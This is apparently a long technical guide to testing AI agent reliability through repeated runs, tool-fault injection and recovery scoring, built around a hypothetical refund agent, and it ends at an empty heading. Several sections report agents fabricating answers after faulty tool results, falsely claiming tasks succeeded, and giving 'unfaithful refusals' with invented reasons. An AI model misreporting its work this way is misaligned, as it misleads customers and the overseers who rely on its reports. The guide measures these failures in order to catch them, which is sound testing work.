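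The same Princeton University team has added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The team also corrected a formula that had scored outcome consistency as zero for every task with mixed results, and stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in a task file and on the web.

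The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how reliability is scored. An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. On the tracker, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 for consistency, close to the 0.83 of the agent with the highest overall reliability. Comparing the slopes of the two trends therefore provides only weak evidence of a lag. The finding that agents often fail tasks they can sometimes solve doesn't depend on this scoring, and Li and colleagues found the same with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. None of these studies covers the strongest models of December 2026.

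### A schedule for a team

The shop can't afford several hundred live runs every time someone edits a prompt. Bhardwaj suggests cheap tests for routine changes and a fixed number of runs before a release. For the refund agent, that could mean:

1. **On every change:** replay recorded runs through the scaffold, test the tools directly and check stored traces against any new rule. These checks need no live model and should pass every time, so a single failure blocks the change.

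2. **After a change to the prompt, the model or a tool:** make live runs on a small set of varied tasks with a sequential test. Bhardwaj recommends a limit of 30 runs per scenario. This should catch large falls, but many smaller ones will end as undecided.

3. **Before a release:** make at least 200 runs of each version on the same tasks, for example 100 tasks with two runs each, and compare the versions task by task. Choose the required pass rate, the smallest fall that matters and the number of runs before looking at any results. For the few requests that must work every time, make enough extra runs to estimate pass^k.

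4. **At regular intervals after the release:** repeat the test on the unchanged agent, because the provider may have updated the model and the shop's own systems may have changed.

Forbidden actions need a separate rule. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures do little harm but a few are catastrophic, so a pass rate alone is a poor guide to risk. If the refund agent sends money to another customer's card once, the team should block the release, even if the other 199 runs were perfect. The team doesn't need a confidence interval, because one confirmed case proves that this version can do it.

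A test without such a case proves much less. After 200 clean runs, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, or up to 150 payments to the wrong card each month for a shop with 10,000 monthly refunds. An agent that makes this mistake once in 1,000 runs has an 82% chance of passing a 200-run test. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 runs without a violation. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Showing that would take about 300,000 clean runs. These limits apply only to requests like the ones in the test.

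The rule can tempt a team to test less, because every extra run is another chance to be blocked. Setting the number of runs in advance removes that option. After a violation, the team should fix the cause and retest on new cases as well as the old one, because an agent's success on cases it was adjusted to pass is little evidence of how it will do on others.

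## Choosing tool failures and injecting them

In most of the tests so far, the refund agent's tools worked. In live use, sometimes the payment service will be slow, the order database will refuse a request, or a cache will return last week's record. A team learns more by causing these failures under controlled conditions than by waiting for them to happen. A tool fault is a failure that a tester deliberately introduces into a tool's behaviour or result to see what the agent does next.

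Engineers used this method long before there were agents. *ReliabilityBench* traces it to research on dependable computing, which by 1990 had a general methodology for injecting hardware and software faults, and to Netflix, which deliberately caused failures in its own live systems. That practice became known as chaos engineering. Kraishan (2026) points out in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that ordinary software either recovers or doesn't, but an agent also writes about what it is doing, so a tester can check separately whether it noticed the problem.

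### Which failures to choose

The right response to a fault depends mainly on how visible it is and how long it lasts. A loud fault returns an explicit error. With a silent fault, the call seems to succeed but its result is wrong or incomplete. A transient fault may clear when the agent retries the call, while a persistent one never does.

| Tool fault | Example for the refund agent | Visibility | Usual duration |
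|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The payment service doesn't answer within 30 seconds | loud | transient |
| Rate limit | The order database replies "too many requests" | loud | transient |
| Refused permission | The agent's account may not issue refunds | loud | persistent |
| Missing tool | The policy tool no longer exists | loud | persistent |
| Renamed parameter | look_up_order now expects "order_id" and rejects "order" | loud | persistent until the agent changes the call |
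| Malformed result | The order record arrives as broken text | silent, unless the scaffold reports an error | either |
| Truncated result | The order record stops before the amount paid | silent | either |
| Stale or altered value | A cached record shows the price before the discount | silent | either |
| Write that does nothing | issue_refund returns "completed", but no refund exists | silent | either |

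The last column shows typical cases, but the tester can choose otherwise. For example, a rate limit is persistent if the provider has suspended the account.

None of the three benchmarks compared later in this section treats a write that does nothing as a separate fault type. A shop should add this fault to its tests, because a customer who reads "We have refunded $40" will expect the money.

The refund agent has four tools that read data and one that writes. Eight of these faults can affect any of the five tools, and the last applies only to issue_refund, which makes 41 combinations. Testing each combination 20 times would take 820 runs. A team can start with the faults that already appear in its logs and those that could do the most damage, such as a timeout during a refund or a wrong price in an order record.

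Some failures happen while every tool works. AWS's guide *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* says teams most often miss disruptions to a business process. An approval may arrive late, another team may change the format of its data, or a later system may reject what the agent sends. For the refund agent, a tester could keep a manager's approval pending for the whole run.

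### Writing a fault specification

A fault specification defines what the test software breaks, when, how and for how long. The one below uses order A173, for which the customer paid $40 after a $10 discount.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Target | look_up_order, when its arguments contain "A173" |
| Trigger | The first matching call in the run |
| Content | The result stops after "list price 50.00", with no error message |
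| Persistence | Persistent: every later lookup of A173 returns the same shortened result |
| Another route to the goal | None: no other tool returns the amount paid, so the agent should pass the case to a human and refund nothing |

Specifying a fault's target by the tool's arguments as well as its name keeps the fault from affecting other orders that the agent may look up. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) specifies targets this way in its test environment, RetryRealistic, so that different models encounter the fault at the same point in the task.

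Faults can also be injected at random instead of by a fixed trigger. At the medium setting in *ReliabilityBench*, each tool call has a 17.5% chance of a fault. This resembles live use, but runs with more calls tend to meet more faults. A run with two calls has a 32% chance of at least one fault, and a run with five calls has a 62% chance. An agent that makes an extra call to check its work therefore gets a harder test than one that doesn't.

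A silent fault has to leave a clue, or the test can't show whether the agent is careful. In the specification above, the policy is to refund the amount paid, and an attentive agent can notice that the order record no longer contains that amount. If the tester instead changed "paid 40.00" to "paid 50.00" and removed the discount, the record would look normal and no agent could detect the error from it. Mazumder and Lia left a good clue when they asked five agents for India's current population. They replaced the tool's answer with the 2011 census figure but kept the year in the result. Three agents reported the old figure as current, and two noticed the year and gave a newer one.

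Testers can also choose how long a fault lasts. In RetryRealistic, each retry after a transient fault has a 50% chance of success, so an agent that sensibly retries twice still fails a quarter of the time. To reduce this noise, a tester can make exactly one call fail and let the next one succeed.

The **Another route** field determines what counts as a good result. If the shop gave the agent a tool for reading receipts, the agent could find the $40 there, and passing the case to a human would no longer be the best outcome. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) identify alternative routes most thoroughly in *When Tools Fail*. They built each task in their benchmark, ToolMaze, as a graph of tool calls before writing the user's request, so that software could list every valid route.

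### Where to inject the fault

A tester can put a fault in the tool itself, in a layer between the agent and the tool, or in a real operating system or server.

Changing the tool is simple when the team owns its code. The tester writes a version of look_up_order that returns the shortened record. But each fault needs its own code, and someone has to make sure the test version never reaches customers.

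A layer between the agent and the tool works with any tool, including ones the team can't change. It compares each call with the specification, then passes it on, blocks it before the tool runs, or lets the tool run and replaces the result. The agent may read the same timeout message from issue_refund whether the call was blocked or the result was replaced. But if the call was blocked, the customer has no refund, whereas if the result was replaced, the money has already moved and a retry could send it again. For a tool that writes, the specification should therefore state whether the action takes place.

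Real components produce the most faithful faults. RetryRealistic uses real files, databases and a local web server. To cause a permission error, Kaynar and colleagues remove all access rights from a file before the run, so the operating system itself produces the error. Every tool that tries to access the file then gets the same error. If a layer blocked only the file-reading tool, the agent could still print the file with a shell command, which the tester may not have intended. With a real file, the agent may also be able to restore the access rights, so the tester has to decide whether to allow that.

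However, real faults are harder to aim at one call and to reset between runs. Even in RetryRealistic, the operating system and the web server produce only three of the nine fault types. The injection layer produces the other six, using the errors that the real components would return. For slow networks and overloaded machines, AWS recommends a separate service that disrupts the infrastructure itself. This tests whether the retry rules and time limits around the agent work as documented.

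### The channel and wording of an error

Scaffolds differ in what they show the model after a tool call times out. One puts the error in the tool's result, another restates it in a separate message, and a third retries the call without ever showing the model an error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested how much such differences matter, using 13 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all far weaker than the best models of December 2026.

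The main experiment tested six of these models in 60 situations where a read-only tool, such as a flight lookup, had just failed. Each situation came in three versions. If the failure was temporary, the model should repeat the call. If the error named a wrong argument, the model should correct that argument. If the tool refused the call and no retry could fix it, the model should stop and tell the user.

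The experiment presented each error in four ways. The error appeared either in the tool's result or in a note in the user's message, with the failed call removed from the context. Each version came with or without one sentence of advice, for example that retrying the same call should succeed. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B chose the right next action.

| How the error arrived | Repeats after a temporary failure | Corrects a wrong argument | Stops after a refusal |
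|---|---|---|---|
| In the tool's result | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| In the tool's result, with advice | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| In a note in the user's message | 100% | 95% | 60% |
| In a note, with advice | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A tester who used only the first form would conclude that this model never retries, while one who used only the third would conclude that it always retries but often fails to stop when it should. Four of the other five models repeated the call in only 12–37% of cases when the error was in the tool's result, but in at least 95% when it was in a note. The fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated the call in 98% of cases even with the first form, but almost never stopped after a refusal in any of the four forms.

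Adding the note also removed the failed call. Woo and colleagues separated these two changes in a second study. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of refusals when the error was in the tool's result, but after only 2% when a note with advice replaced the failed call. When the failed call stayed in the context and the same note followed in a new user message, the model stopped every time.

They then built software that recognizes errors and adds such notes automatically, and tested it on ToolMaze. Success on loud faults rose by 14.2 percentage points for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two larger ones, even though the software gave correct advice for only 30% of ToolMaze's loud errors, wrong advice for 4%, and none for the rest. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks, perhaps because a note improves one decision, while those tasks are scored on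 the outcome of a whole conversation.

No one has shown that the strongest current models are this sensitive to how a fault is delivered. Testers can still easily avoid the problem by injecting the fault before the scaffold formats the result, using an error message copied from the real tool's logs. The model then receives the same text it would in live use. If the scaffold retries failed calls on its own, a transient fault injected at this point may never reach the model, in which case the test measures the whole system's recovery rather than the model's.

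Advice to retry can also do harm. Woo and colleagues used read-only tools in their controlled studies but warn that a repeated payment may go through twice.

### Counting only the faults that took effect

A planned fault does nothing if the agent never makes the call that triggers it. A fault is activated when it takes effect in a run, and the activation rate is the share of runs in which this happens.

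Kraishan measured how often injected faults activated in reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, with 384 planned runs for each of four faults. Timeouts activated in 99% of runs and altered values in 97%, because these faults could affect whichever tool the agent called next. The missing-tool fault activated in only 71% and the renamed-parameter fault in 74%. Both required the agent to call a particular tool, which Kraishan chose from the reference solution, but the agent often didn't call it at the right stage of the run.

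In RetryRealistic, 118 of 2,100 planned faults never fired. A fault can also fire and change nothing. The fault that truncates results fired in 307 runs, but in 84 of them there was nothing to cut, for example because the result was a single row or already an error. A tester should count a silent fault as activated only if the agent received something different from the true result.

Suppose a tester plans 100 runs in which check_eligibility should time out. The fault activates in 72 of them, and the agent recovers in 45 of those, so the recovery rate is 45/72, or 62.5%. Counting the 28 runs without the fault as recoveries would inflate the rate to 73%.

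This mistake can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second agent encounters the fault in 95 of 100 runs and recovers in 62 of them. Its recovery rate is 65.3%, which is higher than the first agent's. But if the five runs without the fault are counted as recoveries, it scores 67% and appears worse than the first agent.

Removing the untouched runs corrects the arithmetic, but the agent's choices still determine which runs remain, as Kraishan acknowledges. An agent that often skips the eligibility check will seldom encounter a fault in that tool, and its recovery rate will cover only the runs in which it made the check. A report should give the activation rate and the result over all planned runs alongside the recovery rate.

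Testers can raise the activation rate in two ways. Zhu and colleagues attach a fault to a group of interchangeable tools. The first one the agent calls becomes faulty, and the others keep working. Testers can also replay a recorded run up to the step before the call and inject the fault there, but this tests only that situation. Otherwise, they have to plan extra runs. At an activation rate of 71%, a team that needs 200 runs with the fault should plan about 282.

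### Testing the injector

A mistake in the injector can look like a mistake by the agent. Kraishan therefore ran a set of automatic checks on every task before collecting any data:

- A clean run, in which the tester planned no failure, never contains an injected fault.
- Each fault activates exactly once, and not before its trigger step.
- An altered value differs from the true one but keeps the same type, so that a number stays a number. (The one exception was an empty result, which the injector replaced with placeholder text.)
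- Altering a result doesn't change the state of the outside system.
- The same inputs always produce the same fault.

The specification for order A173 needs a few more checks. Its fault is persistent, so the check that a fault activates only once is replaced by a check that the third lookup returns the same shortened record as the first. Lookups of other orders must pass through unchanged. If a specification includes another route to the goal, a short script should finish the task by that route while the fault is active. Otherwise the tester may blame the agent for failing at something impossible.

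### Three benchmarks compared

*ReliabilityBench*, ToolMaze and AgentCheck inject faults in different ways. All the models in the table are weaker than the best of December 2026.

| | *ReliabilityBench* | ToolMaze (Zhu and colleagues) | AgentCheck (Mazumder and Lia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20, in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping | 400 chains of tool calls, some with alternative routes | 120 scenarios, ten for each fault type |
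| Faults | Timeouts, rate limits, partial results, changed formats and stale data | Every combination of loud or silent and transient or persistent | 12 types: failed calls, bad data and malicious content |
| Trigger | Chance, at every tool call | First call to a chosen tool or one of its substitutes | A chosen call to a chosen tool |
| Models | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | Nine, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini |
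| Main result | 94–99% of runs succeeded, depending on the fault | Recovery was 37 points lower for silent faults than for loud ones | Agents passed 77 to 105 scenarios, and bad data caused the most failures |

*ReliabilityBench* reports that rate limits lowered the success rate most: 93.75% of runs succeeded, compared with 98.75% for timeouts. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is only four, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The benchmark also compared a simple agent with one that writes reflections on its failures before retrying. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 loud faults and the reflecting one from 35 of 52, but this difference is also too small to be sure of.

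ToolMaze has many more tasks, and its recovery rate counts only runs that encountered the fault. When the prompt warned of possible tool failures, the nine models recovered on average from 81% of loud transient faults and 38% of loud persistent ones. They recovered from about 28% of silent transient faults and about 18% of silent persistent ones. The models did better when a task offered a simple substitute for the broken tool than when it offered none, but they did worse again as the number of possible routes grew.

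The warning greatly improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate when tools failed. The model finished 77% of tasks when every tool worked. With loud transient faults, it finished 49% under an ordinary prompt and 75.5% with the warning. With silent persistent faults, it finished 6% under the ordinary prompt and 25% with the warning. A team should therefore test with the prompt it uses in production, because a warning added only for the test would make the agent look more robust than it is.

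Zhu and colleagues also conclude that recovery improves more slowly with model size than performance on ordinary tasks does. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point increase in success when tools worked, but only a 4.9-point increase in recovery. This is weak evidence about the effect of size itself, because there were only six models, and they came from several companies and differed in much more than size.

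Woo and colleagues found that on ToolMaze's simplest tasks, a run with a transient fault passes only if the model itself calls the failed tool at least twice. If the scaffold retries the call without involving the model, the run therefore fails even when it gets the right answer and would satisfy the user.

In AgentCheck, the five agents (Gemini 2.5 Flash appears twice, with different scaffolds) passed 92% of the scenarios with failed calls and 92% of those with malicious content, but only 48% of those with bad data. ToolMaze also found that silent faults are harder. The size of the gap depends partly on the pass criteria, because an agent can pass after a failed call just by reporting the error, whereas with bad data it must first notice that something is wrong. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and advise treating the finding as a hypothesis.

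### Reproducing a failure and confirming a fix

AgentCheck's main use is to test a repair against the same fault that revealed the problem. It runs the agent up to three times on one task:

1. In the clean run, the agent uses its real tools, and the software saves every result.
2. In the faulted run, the agent starts again and receives the saved results, except that the software changes one of them. Automatic checks then show what went wrong.
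3. In the mitigated run, the developer adds a possible fix, and the software injects the same fault at the same call. If every check that failed in the second run now passes, it reports the fix as confirmed.

In one example, the agent had to validate the timing rule for a scheduled job. In the clean run, the tool returned a verdict and the agent reported it. In the faulted run, the call timed out, and Llama 3.3 70B claimed that the rule was valid and that it had created the job. For the third run, the developer added a wrapper that repeats a call after a timeout. The agent then received the tool's verdict and reported it correctly.

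Mazumder and Lia tried several fixes on all of Llama's scenarios. The combined version included the retry wrapper, stricter handling of result formats and a filter for malicious instructions. The table shows how many of ten scenarios passed.

| Fault | No fix | Retry | Combined fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Refused permission | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Stale data | 4 | 3 | 3 |
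| Contradictory data | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Empty result | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Retrying fixed the faults that raised errors but barely helped with the silent ones, because the wrapper retries a call only after an error.

The result for refused permission looks too good, because repeating a request doesn't normally give an agent permission. AgentCheck changes the result of only one call, so the retry probably reached the saved result of the clean run, in which the agent had permission. A tester who specified this fault as persistent would have seen the retry fail and looked for a different fix.

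The confirmation covers only the checks that failed before, so a fix that breaks something else can still count as confirmed. Retrying alone passed all ten timeout scenarios, but the combined fixes passed only six, which shows that fixes can interfere with each other. Results also vary by chance. Without any fix, Llama handled eight of the ten server errors in one pass and five in another. Before accepting a repair, a team should repeat the faulted and mitigated runs several times, rerun the clean task, and try the fix on other faults.

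### A ready-made toolkit

Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing* documents a ready-made injection layer for the Strands agent framework. The tester writes a case that names a tool and a fault, and adds a plugin to the agent. The rest of the agent's code stays the same. The plugin can cancel a call and return a timeout, a network error, an execution error or a validation error. It can also let the call run and then shorten, remove or corrupt parts of the result. One command pairs each task in a list with each fault in another, and an option adds a clean run of each task for comparison. With that option, two tasks and two faults produce six cases.

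The built-in timeout fault cancels the call, so no money moves when issue_refund times out in a test. The team has to write its own fault to test the more dangerous case, in which the refund succeeds but the reply is lost.

The toolkit also includes judges that score how well the agent recovered and how clearly it explained the failure. Both give 0.5 when no failure occurred, such as when the agent never calls the faulty tool. Those runs still count toward the average, so the team should remove them before comparing scores.

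## Judging whether the agent recovered

Once a fault has taken effect, a team has to decide what counts as a good response. Suppose every lookup of order A173 returns a record that stops after the list price of $50, so the agent never sees that the customer paid $40. The agent could respond in several ways:

| What the agent does | Notices | Changes plan | Keeps repeating a dead call | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
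| Refunds $50 and calls it "the amount you paid" | no | no | no | fabrication |
| Writes that the amount paid is missing, then does the same | yes | no | no | fabrication |
| Looks up the order until it runs out of steps | yes | no | yes | honest failure |
| Looks it up once more, then passes the case to a human and says why | yes | yes | no | honest failure |
| Finds the $40 on a receipt and refunds that amount | yes | yes | no | correct |

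The last run is possible only if the shop gives the agent a tool for reading receipts. A test that checks only for a $40 refund would fail all four of the other runs, even though they need different fixes. An agent that misses the gap needs a better check on its data. One that sees the gap and pays $50 anyway needs a rule against doing so, and one that keeps repeating the lookup needs a limit on retries.

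### Scoring each stage

Kraishan's study, the source of the activation rates above, also scored these stages separately, in 1,920 runs of six models on 24 tasks. All six are far weaker than the best models of December 2026. A judge read one tool call, its result and the agent's next message, without knowing whether there was a fault, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Code checked the other stages. A run counted as recovered if it left the outside system in the same state as a clean run by the same model.

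| Fault | Agent reported a problem | End state matched a clean run | Three or more calls in a row to one tool | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | not measured | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| Altered value (silent) | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of loud faults and 58.8% of silent ones, but they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the clean runs, where the call had worked. The silent fault therefore raised the rate of reported problems by 32 points, and the loud ones raised it by 64.5. Without the clean runs for comparison, an agent that reported a problem in every run would get a perfect score for noticing faults.

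A change of plan is harder to score because the right change depends on the fault. Kraishan counted any next action that differed from the failed call as a change of plan. Repeating the same call is often right after a timeout, but it doesn't count as one under this measure. A tester can avoid this by listing the acceptable responses in the fault specification.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) shows why the recovery should match the failure. The paper's software retries after a timeout, repairs malformed arguments and fetches stale data again. When allowed only one recovery attempt, it completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for software that always retried and 88.2% for software that always made a new plan. The main tests used scripted tools with no live model, so they support the recovery rules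 but don't show that an agent would choose them by itself.

Agents often called the same tool three or more times in a row, but they repeated the same arguments in only 0.8–1.8% of faulted runs. Most of the repeats were attempts to fix the call, so the figures for repeated calls look worse than they are.

Agents recovered about as often when they noticed the fault (55.6% of runs) as when they didn't (55.7%). But these figures combine all the fault types, and the altered value was both the hardest to notice and one of the least damaging to the end state. Among faults of the same type, noticing was associated with better recovery, though the link weakened when Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

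### Why the clean runs matter

Two clean runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The recovery rate after timeouts was 59.6%, a drop of 3.7 points, which is within the normal variation between runs. Without the clean-run baseline, a tester could wrongly blame timeouts for all of the roughly four in ten runs that didn't recover. The renamed parameter and the altered value also caused no drop beyond normal variation, and only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery.

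Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, clean runs matched each other 84.4% of the time, and faulted runs matched the clean run 68.3% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 41.7% and 42.1%. The faults therefore had a measurable effect on Claude and almost none on DeepSeek, though the faulted runs alone would suggest that Claude handles faults much better. This doesn't show that DeepSeek is more robust, because the measure has little room to detect harm when an agent's clean runs disagree this often.

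Two different end states can also both be acceptable, so for the refund agent it is better to check that the refund is right than to compare each run with a single clean run. The clean pass rate is still needed as a baseline. If the agent passes 90 of 100 clean runs and 84 of 100 runs with a timeout, the timeout lowered the pass rate by about 6 percentage points, not 16.

An end-state check also misses faults that affect only what the agent says. If the agent reads a wrong delivery date and repeats it to the customer, the database stays correct, so the tester also has to score the reply.

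### Correct, honest or fabricated

Kaynar and colleagues compared the final answers from 2,100 runs with injected faults against the known correct answers. The four agents answered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs and fabricated an answer in 6% to 26%.

| Agent | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
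| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 were correct about equally often, but Claude fabricated more than three times as often. A success rate alone would hide this difference. The figures include runs in which the fault never took effect. "Honest failure" also covers runs with no answer at all, so Llama 8B's high share doesn't necessarily mean that it detected that it couldn't answer.

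When a fault persists, the agent can be right to report that it couldn't finish the task. If every lookup of A173 is incomplete and no other tool has the amount paid, the agent can't know how much to refund. It should hand the case to a human, and the test should count that as a pass. If a receipt tool is available, or a second lookup would have worked, handing off the case means the agent gave up too early.

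Zhu and colleagues follow this rule in ToolMaze. When a tool fails permanently and there is no other route, an agent passes only by stopping and reporting the problem. The ordinary prompt told agents to complete every part of the task, and under it Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 9% of these cases with loud faults and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 6%. A prompt that mentioned possible failures and told agents to stop if a step was impossible raised the pass rates to 60% and 21%, respectively. A team that wants agents to report such failures honestly should therefore check that its own prompt allows them to stop.

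Some refusals are dishonest. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) distinguish an honest report from an "unfaithful refusal", in which the agent withholds the answer but invents a reason. If the policy tool times out and the refund agent replies that the shop doesn't refund damaged goods, that reply is false and should not get credit for caution. They also label "hedged" answers, which give a value with a warning. A hedge makes the reply less misleading, but it doesn't undo the payment if the agent also refunds the doubtful $50.

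### What leads an agent to fabricate

In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, the type of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than the choice of model. Truncated data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. When the operating system refused access to a file, only 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1% in honest failure. (The agents could not restore the access rights themselves in this test.)

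These faults differed in more than their content, so Kaynar and colleagues ran another experiment that changed only what the tool returned. The tasks, the faulty call and the persistence of the fault stayed the same.

| Returned content | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
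| Explicit refusal | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents were much more likely to find the right answer when the tool refused than when it gave them part of the data. A refusal makes it obvious that they need another source. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal, but the difference was small for Llama 8B (37% against 33%).

Sethi and colleagues found an even larger difference with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. They forced it to call a tool that always returned something unusable. The model never gave a dishonest answer when the result had an error status, but 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the status was "ok" and the tool had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". That figure includes answers that repeated the useless text as if it were the value.

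Repeated retries don't seem to be the main cause of fabrication. On persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. The type of fault probably explains much of this gap, because truncated data gives an agent no visible failure to retry.

### When judges can agree

Kaynar and colleagues also compared two ways of grading the same 216 runs. Two judges agreed on 67% of runs when they sorted the agents' behaviour into categories such as retry loops, drifting from the goal and fabrication. They agreed on 94% when they compared each final answer with the correct one and chose among the three endings.

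Some agreement happens by chance, and more of it when there are fewer categories. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.58 for the behaviour categories and 0.91 for the endings, so the endings are the safer basis for a verdict. Kraishan also had trouble with fine distinctions. A judge and a person reached a kappa of only 0.47 when they had to separate agents that acknowledged a problem from those that noticed it and explained it away. Kappa rose to 0.69 when they only had to decide whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

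The high agreement on endings depends on giving the judges the correct answer. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether judges could spot runs in which the agent claimed success but the final state showed that it failed. Such runs made up 45–48% of the failures in customer-service tasks where only the agent could act. Even with the full task specification, none of the five judges scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges tended to trust confident closing language. A tester who plants the fault usually knows the right answer and should give it to the judge.

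### Stronger models and false results

Stronger models also pass on false results. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaced the answers in web search results with plausible wrong ones, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated the false answer about half the time.

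Trusting a search result isn't always a mistake, since agents search for things they don't know. But these models adopted the false answer in 33–40% of cases even on questions they had answered correctly without searching. *When Tools Lie* (2026) reports a smaller test in which Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet solved every graded maths problem with working tools, but only 21 of 29 and 22 of 27, respectively, with corrupted results. The sample is too small to show that the stronger model is better at resisting corrupted results.

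*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. Each task asked how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. In the faulted runs, the service might, for example, ignore one condition and return too high a count. The models gave a wrong count in 59% to 89% of these runs, and Sol did worst.

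This is less damning than it sounds, because nothing in the response revealed the fault and an agent could detect it only by sending extra queries. But the problem is realistic. The same study tested 15 public research services and found that 11 silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake in a request, including one that returned a count 691 times too high.

None of these models is among the strongest of December 2026, so the rates may be lower for the best current ones.

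### What prompts can fix

Telling the agent to be careful is the simplest remedy, but the results vary widely. Kraishan tested an instruction to check every tool result on both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and found no measurable difference. The models detected 60.6% of silent faults without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but it did not fall on truncated data, where it was 38% before and 40% after.

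Other prompts worked much better. The ToolMaze warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate on silent transient faults from 7% to 43%. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%.

How easy the errors were to notice probably explains much of the difference. Zhu and colleagues designed false results that an agent could detect by common sense, such as a negative price. Many of Sethi and colleagues' results were plainly unusable. Kraishan changed numbers by 20–60% or dropped an item from a list, which is harder to spot. Instructions for handling strange results don't help when nothing in the result shows that it is wrong. Since every result in Sethi and colleagues' benchmark was unusable, a team should also test the status sentence with working tools, to check that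 it doesn't make the agent refuse tasks it could complete.

### Whether written reasoning helps

Kaynar and colleagues reran their tests without letting agents write out their reasoning before acting. The share of correct answers stayed the same, but fabrication rose for all four models. The overall rate went from 17.3% to 25.6%, and the rate on truncated data went from 38% to 52%.

Kraishan's results seem to point the other way. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than non-reasoning models from the same family. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but did not differ significantly in recovery. The drop in noticing was clearest for Qwen3. For Claude it depended on the statistical method, and for DeepSeek it was too small to be sure of.

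The two studies made different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning from the same agents. Kraishan's non-reasoning models could still write between tool calls, so that study compared less deliberation with more. The measures also differed, because Kraishan's judge checked whether the agent mentioned a problem in what it said next. An agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it was counted as having missed it. Reasoning models may do more of their checking for faults in their private reasoning, which would fit with their changing course more often.

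Yang and colleagues scored final answers, so their results support this explanation. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B repeated false search results 57.7% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the ordinary version. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 63.1% and 81.9%. Reasoning therefore probably reduces the number of false answers, even if it doesn't make agents more likely to mention a problem.

Reasoning is not a reliable safeguard, though. Yang and colleagues found traces in which an agent doubted a result and even wrote the correct value, then gave the user the false one. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) gave two DeepSeek models up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning on ToolMaze tasks with silent faults. The two models together completed 27 of 160 tasks, the same number as without reasoning.

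### Checking results and answers with code

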